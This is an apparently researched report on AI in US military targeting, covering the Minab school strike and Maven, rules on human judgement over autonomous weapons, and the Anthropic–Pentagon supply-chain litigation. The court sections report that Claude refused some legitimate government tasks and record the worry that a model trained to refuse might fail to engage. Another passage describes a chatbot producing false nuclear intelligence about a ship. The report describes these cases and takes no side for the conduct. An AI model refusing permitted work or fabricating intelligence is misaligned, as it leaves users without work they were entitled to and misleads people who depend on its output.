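This view has considerable merit. People created the false label before the war. If staff had drawn up the target list by hand from the same database, they could easily have included the school. American forces have also made mistakes of this kind without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

But Albergotti was writing in March, six months before officials from the investigation said heavy reliance on Maven was one of the causes. The false label explains why the school was considered as a target, but not why nobody corrected the record before the strike. The officials attribute that failure to the rush, the staff cuts and misplaced faith in the software. Their account could be true even if Maven did not malfunction or decide anything by itself.

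It is less certain how much the lost time mattered, because more time would have helped only if someone had used it to question the label. Analysts had looked at the building several times in the years before the war, with no deadline like the one in February, and still left the label in place.

The United States also chose the deadline, since it decided when the war would start and the Minab site was a fixed building. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguishes a rush to hit pre-planned targets from a response to an attack, when there is no time to plan. Software like Maven makes such a deadline easier to set, because a commander who knows that staff can prepare a target list in minutes has less reason to ask for another week. Defense One concluded from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it.

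A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand tools like Maven differently from what the contract specifies.

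The denial may well describe the contract accurately, and it is compatible with the officials' account, since they blame the way staff used Maven. But Palantir has people inside Centcom's headquarters who keep the software running. If they knew of a false belief about what the software checked, they would have been well placed to correct it. Karen Gibson, a retired general who once ran intelligence at Centcom, says that a commander will ultimately be held responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". US targeting doctrine also makes commanders responsible for the decision to strike.

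### Whether more automated checks would have helped

Some people draw the opposite lesson from Minab, that the military used too little AI. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and an internet search could have turned up the school. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June. Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. According to a person familiar with the work, the feature has already caught some anomalies.

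The argument is convincing for this error. The school could be found on the internet, and the changes were visible from space. Using the 2019 remark required no AI, only a connection between two databases.

An automated check also creates work. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 targets have dangerously outdated labels. A check catches 8 of them but also raises false alarms on 5% of the other targets, so staff receive about 58 alerts, only 8 of them real. Investigating the alerts at half an hour each would take about 29 hours, which is manageable in a campaign planned over several weeks. If staff had only days to approve more than 1,000 targets, they might dismiss most of the alerts after a glance. The two outdated labels that the check missed would also look safer, because staff would know that the software had found nothing wrong with them.

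AI can also introduce false intelligence. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* recounts an episode during the war that sources described to CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship, including details of its manifest, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to write this up as an intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked into where the report had come from and found that a chatbot had helped produce it. Apparently nobody did the same check on the label on the Minab school.

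The Pentagon says it already has some AI for protecting civilians. In a report to Congress, it described a layer of civilian data for Maven and an AI assistant that it said cut the time to validate such data by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this and that doing the validation faster does not make it more accurate. They also ask why the military was not already using these tools if they work.

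Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they do not get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing tasks can make these errors happen faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

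### The UN finding and the unreleased report

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The attacks were the Minab strike and another the same day that hit a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd and killed 22 civilians, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is an investigators' standard, well below the proof a criminal court needs to convict.

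The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar argument in March about outdated intelligence. Under this reasoning, it makes little difference whether a person or a program put the school on the list, because the attacking state has the duty to verify a target. Shoker and Dorsey add that better technology can raise the standard. If software makes an extra check feasible, a military that has the software will find it harder to justify skipping the check.

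Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. After the finding, a White House spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, but Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile.

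Accounts of that inquiry's progress are inconsistent. Bloomberg's sources said in June that the investigators had submitted their work in April and that Centcom was reviewing it. According to *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had for months failed to launch the final phase. By September officials were saying that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months.

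In October Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said at the time that the investigation was still going on. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

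## Military rules on human judgement in the use of force

The main US rule on human judgement in war covers weapons, but the military uses Maven mostly before anyone fires one. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy of the same name. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds only the Pentagon, and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, and that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

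### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it recognises is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can call it off. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, such as a missile that homes in on a ship an officer picked out, engages only targets that an operator has selected. Software can find, track and rank possible targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. In the terms used earlier, a semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an autonomous one has a human on the loop or none.

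An operator may also select a "specific target group" with one decision. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a case where this rule is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group the commander approved or selecting its own targets.

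The directive leaves out cyber tools, unarmed drones, mines and any system that is not a weapon system.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part at both stages. The third official is the head of research before development and the head of acquisition before use. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement and that its design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

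Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects, not people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the incoming attack must also be too fast or too large for slower methods to stop. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are exempt as well. In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review, but the waiver clause does not cover the general requirement to design weapons to allow human judgement.

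Much therefore depends on how the Pentagon classifies a weapon, which in turn depends on how it *intends* to use the weapon. The directive calls for officials to document a decision that a weapon is exempt, which is better than nothing. But as with the Department of Homeland Security's exemptions from the rules on high-impact AI, the organisation that wants the system also decides whether the stricter process applies.

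When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of its policy on autonomous weapons, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the policy "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Tan knows of no report that the US military has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but notes that the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so.

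### What "appropriate levels" requires

The directive never defines its central phrase. Tan writes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for passing up a chance to clarify the phrase.

The American position has some merit. A sailor defending a ship from a missile and an officer choosing which house to bomb need very different amounts of time, and a single fixed time would be absurd for one of them. But a standard that adjusts to every context is hard to breach, because a breach can be found only after someone establishes what was appropriate, and the people best placed to do that are the ones who approved the weapon.

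The phrase is also mainly a design requirement. The weapon must *allow* judgement, with controls that trained operators readily understand and clear feedback on what the system is doing. Separate clauses require operators to be suitably trained and to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. A weapon could pass every design test and then go to a unit whose commander wants an approval every few seconds, which would leave operators little time for judgement.

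### Why recommendation software mostly escapes

Suppose a program suggests a building, an officer approves it and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. A person selected the target, so the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. The program itself doesn't fire anything, and if it does not count as a weapon system, the directive does not apply to it.

A program that suggests targets might count as part of a weapon, because the directive's list of semi-autonomous functions includes "cuing potential targets to operators". The weapon would then be semi-autonomous, so the program would have to meet the general design and testing rules but would not need approval from the three senior officials. The strike on the school in Minab could have complied with every rule on weapon autonomy, because the missiles presumably went where people had sent them.

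*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself, including software that commands other weapons. The change is sensible and would matter a great deal once such software runs without an operator. It would do little about Maven as the Pentagon describes it today, because software that waits for a person to click doesn't engage targets without further intervention, even if that person gives the decision little thought.

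Other Pentagon policies do cover recommendation software, but they are weaker. The department's ethical principles for AI require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, though that number may fall because some of the projects were at an early stage. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day". The office that teaches them had filled three of its 10 posts as of February 2026, and the GAO thought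 it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Eighty targets in an hour

Britain, NATO and campaigners describe the human role in different terms. Since 2022, Britain has held that weapons that identify, select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO adopted principles in 2021 under which AI should be used with appropriate judgement and care, and with clear human responsibility. Many campaigners and some states want *meaningful human control*, under which a person must understand what a weapon does and be able to change it.

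Suppose software recommends 80 targets and one operator approves them all in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

| Formula | Does it cover the software? | Are 80 approvals an hour acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| US: appropriate levels of human judgement | Weakly or not at all | Yes, unless someone decides the level was inappropriate |
| Britain: context-appropriate human involvement | Only as part of a weapon | Depends on the targets and the limits set in advance |
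| NATO: judgement and care, with clear responsibility | Yes, as an AI application | Probably, if it is clear who is responsible |
| Meaningful human control | Depends on the proposal | Only if 45 seconds is enough to understand each target |

If the 80 targets are rocket launchers firing from open desert, and the operator sees each one on live video, 45 seconds is plenty. All four formulas would probably permit the strikes. Britain might not require the 80 clicks, since under its policy people can exercise control by setting a weapon's limits beforehand.

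Now suppose the targets are 80 houses that software picked from phone records, and the operator has time to read only an address and a score for each. Under the American and NATO wording, a critic can argue that this is too little judgement, but the commander can reply that it was appropriate to a fast campaign. The British formula has the same weakness, because time pressure is part of the context. Meaningful human control is the clearest standard here, and the operator's review does not meet it.

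Tan considers "meaningful human control" just as ambiguous as the American phrase. The words alone are, but some supporters have made the idea more precise. In a coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". An inspector can measure both the time and the information. If checking one house properly takes five minutes, an operator can check 12 in an hour. A commander who wants 80 houses checked within an hour would need seven operators, and a single operator would need most of a working day.

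### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not release, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV carried its report. The document describes today's systems as having a human in the loop, "in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

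The doctrine also warns that forces must avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says the use of AI raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

The reply describes the present and the doctrine a possible future, so both can be accurate. Doctrine alone does not authorise a weapon, which would still have to go through the senior review unless exempt. But staff plan and train from doctrine, and they learn from it which way the Pentagon expects to go. The public cannot read it. Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, has said that humans must make decisions over life and death, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

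On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum does not mention human judgement. It calls for AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop would meet that definition.

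The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 wording, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", still seems to be the standard.

Another clause, which may matter more for software like Maven, ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. It told officials to keep the policy as consistent as appropriate with rules such as M-25-21, the White House memorandum on civilian agencies' AI. Such a policy could cover a targeting program whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. It could also repeat the weaknesses of M-25-21, including the unsettled question of when AI is a principal basis for a decision that an official signs.

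### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the standard into law. Its draft of the annual defence bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but partly define it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. However, the draft also urges the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

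The records would probably be the most useful part, because after a mistaken strike investigators could see what the software had recommended and why, which is very hard to reconstruct from anonymous interviews. But the office that would test whether the systems work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican introduced a separate House bill in July to ensure that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The bill goes further on recommended targets, requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. In the example, this would add 80 checks, and the hour would no longer be enough. The checks would help only if the second source does not rely on the same database as the first.

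The wording of Rep. Don Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) is looser than the bill's aim. The bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for an intentionally lethal use. Because of the "or", a person who only watches the system might satisfy the requirement. The second-source rule would also expire after five years.

### Project Agincourt

On 30 September Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year Pentagon effort to bring the military's drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project must propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October that year.

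It isn't settled how much of this needs legislation from Congress. Vincent writes that a new command requires a change in the law, while National Law Review says the president can create one under existing powers but may need legislation to give it its own budget and purchasing authority. The Senate's draft defence bill includes a similar command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as uncertain.

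The command would not change Directive 3000.09, but its mission would be to build unmanned weapons quickly and cheaply, which would put pressure on the people who review them. A memo on defences against drones, which Hegseth signed two days before the announcement, shows how this might happen. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that anyone who rejects a request to use one must sign an explanation. Rejecting a request therefore takes more work than approving it, as with Britain's immigration enforcement tool. This bias towards approval is defensible for a device that shoots down drones, but it would be much less so for software that picks out people.

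### The case for less human involvement

The best argument for taking people out of some decisions comes from defence. In a hypothetical attack, 30 drones fly at a base at 50 metres a second, and radar picks them up 5 kilometres away, which gives the defenders 100 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to approve each shot can stop at most 10 drones, so at least 20 will get through. The targets are machines, and a person decided in advance that anything approaching the base in this way is hostile. Directive 3000.09 already exempts weapons used for this kind of defence from senior review if an operator supervises them. An operator could also select all the drones as one group, but that would work less well if they came separately and from several directions.

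Jamming is another reason to make drones more autonomous. Most drones depend on a radio link to an operator, and CSIS notes that many become useless when the enemy cuts it. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works without the link, and it needs fewer people. A single strike by a small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and the commander who decides to engage. With more autonomy, an army can use more drones and keep more of its soldiers away from the front.

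CSIS argues that Russia is learning from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Its evidence is a little shaky, since it writes in one place that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and in another that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Still, an army that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't, and a democratic government has good reason to worry about that.

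Some supporters also expect fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine with no fear for its own survival can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. The April doctrine suggests that AI can compare data from several sources to check whether information about a target is true.

### The replies

The argument for automating drone defence is sound, but it applies only when an incoming attack limits the time to decide and the targets are unmanned. Neither condition held in the opening strikes on Iran, where the United States chose the day and many targets were buildings, which can have people inside. The argument does not by itself justify automatic selection of houses as targets.

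The argument from jamming has a similar limit, because a drone that loses its link can still attack the tank its operator chose without choosing a different one. As for Russia, an army can experiment with autonomy before relying on it in battle, and CSIS itself recommends starting in training and exercises.

The hope that AI will reduce errors is harder to dismiss, because people make terrible mistakes in war and software may well come to make fewer of some kinds. But showing this requires counting the errors, and if three of 10 project officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their system after deployment, the Pentagon cannot yet show that its AI is more accurate than the people it would replace. The errors also have to be comparable, but a tired analyst may misidentify one building, while a fault in a widely used program can affect a whole target list.

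Others doubt that the present safeguards are enough, even with a person in the loop. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is the notice of a congressional hearing held in September. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not ensure real control over decisions that AI has shaped. If approvals are already a formality, the better conclusion is that they need more time and better information, at least where the decision is not urgent. An advocate of speed might instead use the same objection to argue for autonomy, on the grounds that little would be lost by removing the approvals.

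Some critics would object to lethal autonomous weapons however accurate they were. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has called them "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", objects to a machine making the decision to kill at all.

### The UN talks

In 2013 states agreed to hold expert discussions on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2016 they agreed to set up a formal group of government experts. In 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace set the goal of a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. As of July 2026 states had not concluded such a treaty, and Tan attributes much of this failure to disagreement over how to define these weapons. The convention also works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The experts were due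 to submit their work to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

Even a successful treaty might not cover the systems used in Gaza and Iran. If states define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, as the Pentagon does, the ban would not apply to a program that recommends 80 targets to an operator, as long as the operator clicks to approve them.

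## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may limit military use of AI

For a time, a supplier's terms of use limited military AI more clearly than the Pentagon's directive did. Anthropic, whose Claude model became part of Maven, barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop these limits in 2026, the Pentagon declared it a security risk and excluded it from defence work.

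### How the negotiations broke down

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce them. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

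That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law would not rule them out.

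Michael believed the company wanted a say in operations. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

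On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and essential. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Hegseth signed the formal supply-chain risk designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract wording.

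### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude a risky supplier. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law. Congress wrote both with sabotage in mind, but they define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
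| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, calling the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in Reason's *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

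In August Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused § 3252. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. One of the memo's reasons was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

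The D.C. Circuit rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over a contract term and had never retaliated during the company's earlier years of advocacy, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two courts' findings are hard to reconcile, but they concern different measures. Hegseth's February order tried to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on unrelated business. A customer unhappy with contract terms has no need to do that. The § 4713 ban covers only work for the Pentagon, so a contract dispute explains it better.

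### Whether influence over a model is a security risk

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped this claim. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic could not access it or shut it down. To change Claude, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly train limits into a future model and that the tests might miss them, according to a company filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

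Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted this concern. He held that training a model to refuse tasks is a way to "manipulate" it, whatever the motive, though he said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as finding the company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear, in his view, that a defence system might "fail to engage". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused for government users, though Anthropic later resolved those problems. In the example Lin discusses, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

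Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat.

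The worry about testing has some substance, because tests can miss rare refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses one legitimate request in 10,000. A test of 1,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, but a military that makes 100,000 requests should expect about ten refusals. But tests of any supplier's model have the same limitation, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon trusted the company. Anthropic had insisted on limits, but it had done so openly, and a company planning secret sabotage would have little reason to start a public argument first.

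If the power to influence a product is enough to make its supplier a risk, the law covers nearly the whole software industry. National Law Review gives the examples of a company that can cut off customers who don't pay and one that can send out updates. Katsas also relied on Anthropic's willingness to use its influence, so later courts could read the decision more narrowly.

The law also required Hegseth to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

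On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon and its contractors are not allowed to use Claude in defence work, but other federal agencies can use it.

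### What other suppliers accepted

In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. His company competes with OpenAI, and how the layer works is not public. If the layer can block requests, it might count as manipulation under Katsas's reading. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

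The military also uses Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Vladeck's *234. DOJ, Citizen Suits, and the xAI Litigation* describes a Justice Department filing in a pollution lawsuit over an xAI data centre. The filing cites the military's reliance on Grok, including in strikes on Iran. Vladeck's account does not mention any limits on how the military may use the model.

### The president, the supplier or the courts

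The democratic case for letting the president set the limits is that voters chose him. They can vote his party out if they dislike how he fights a war, but they cannot remove Amodei. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. Commanders also need to know that their software will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

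But "all lawful uses" restrains the executive only where the law already does. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. Voters also cannot punish a use of AI they never hear about, and the Pentagon kept even its April targeting doctrine from the public.

A supplier can answer that it is not making policy when it declines to sell its product for purposes where it knows the product fails, since the government remains free to buy from someone else. In a free country a company should be able to do that without being labelled a threat. This defence works well for a fixed limit that both sides know in advance, but badly for the arrangement Michael described, in which officers would have to call the company during an operation.

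The main objection to letting a company set these limits is that its values could just as easily be bad. If a supplier's owner sympathised with an invader and barred the use of its model to defend an ally, many people who support Anthropic's limits would want the government to overrule him. A supplier can also drop its limits whenever they become too expensive. And if a competitor accepts the work, the limits may keep the company's conscience clear but leave people under the same surveillance.

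Courts are independent of both sides and can make the government produce evidence. The claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during operations did not hold up when tested this way. But judges are unelected, usually become involved late, and defer heavily to the military in wartime. They also answer only the legal questions before them, and neither court decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

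### Congress and O'Keefe's proposal

Congress has the best democratic claim to set the limits. Its members are elected, they usually debate in public, and a statute binds every president and supplier. If a statute had already banned both uses, Anthropic could probably have accepted "all lawful uses". But Congress is slow and cannot foresee every choice made in designing an AI system.

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, suggests that Congress should approve specific AI systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders and may face prosecution if they obey them, but the threat of prosecution would not deter an AI system built to obey. Such a system could eventually do the work of a whole department, so its design may matter as much as the choice of who runs the department.

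Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases" and ban AI in them by default. O'Keefe suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments. Mass surveillance of Americans would almost certainly fall within this list, but target selection in Iran would not. Deportation is mostly a civil matter, so the list might not cover immigration enforcement either unless Congress added it.

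Two exceptions would apply from the start. Agencies could develop and test systems without permission, since they would need something specific to show Congress. Congress could also approve whole classes of low-risk systems in advance, perhaps including "narrow" AI built for limited tasks. This second exception could be too generous, since the US detention tool that stopped recommending release was far simpler than a language model.

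For anything else, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards and test results, and who could use the system and for what. Congress could negotiate changes, such as an expiry date or regular reports, and would then pass an ordinary law approving that deployment. The president would have to sign it, or Congress would have to override a veto. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

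O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems, but argues that automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. At present, the executive can usually go ahead when Congress does nothing, whereas his default ban would make it wait for Congress to act.

The delay could still be serious because suppliers often replace their models. If, hypothetically, approval took nine months and a supplier released a new model every four months, two newer models would be available by the time Congress approved the first. O'Keefe would let Congress authorise some changes in advance, such as security fixes. But a new model may behave quite differently from the one Congress examined, so authorising replacements in advance would undo much of the review.

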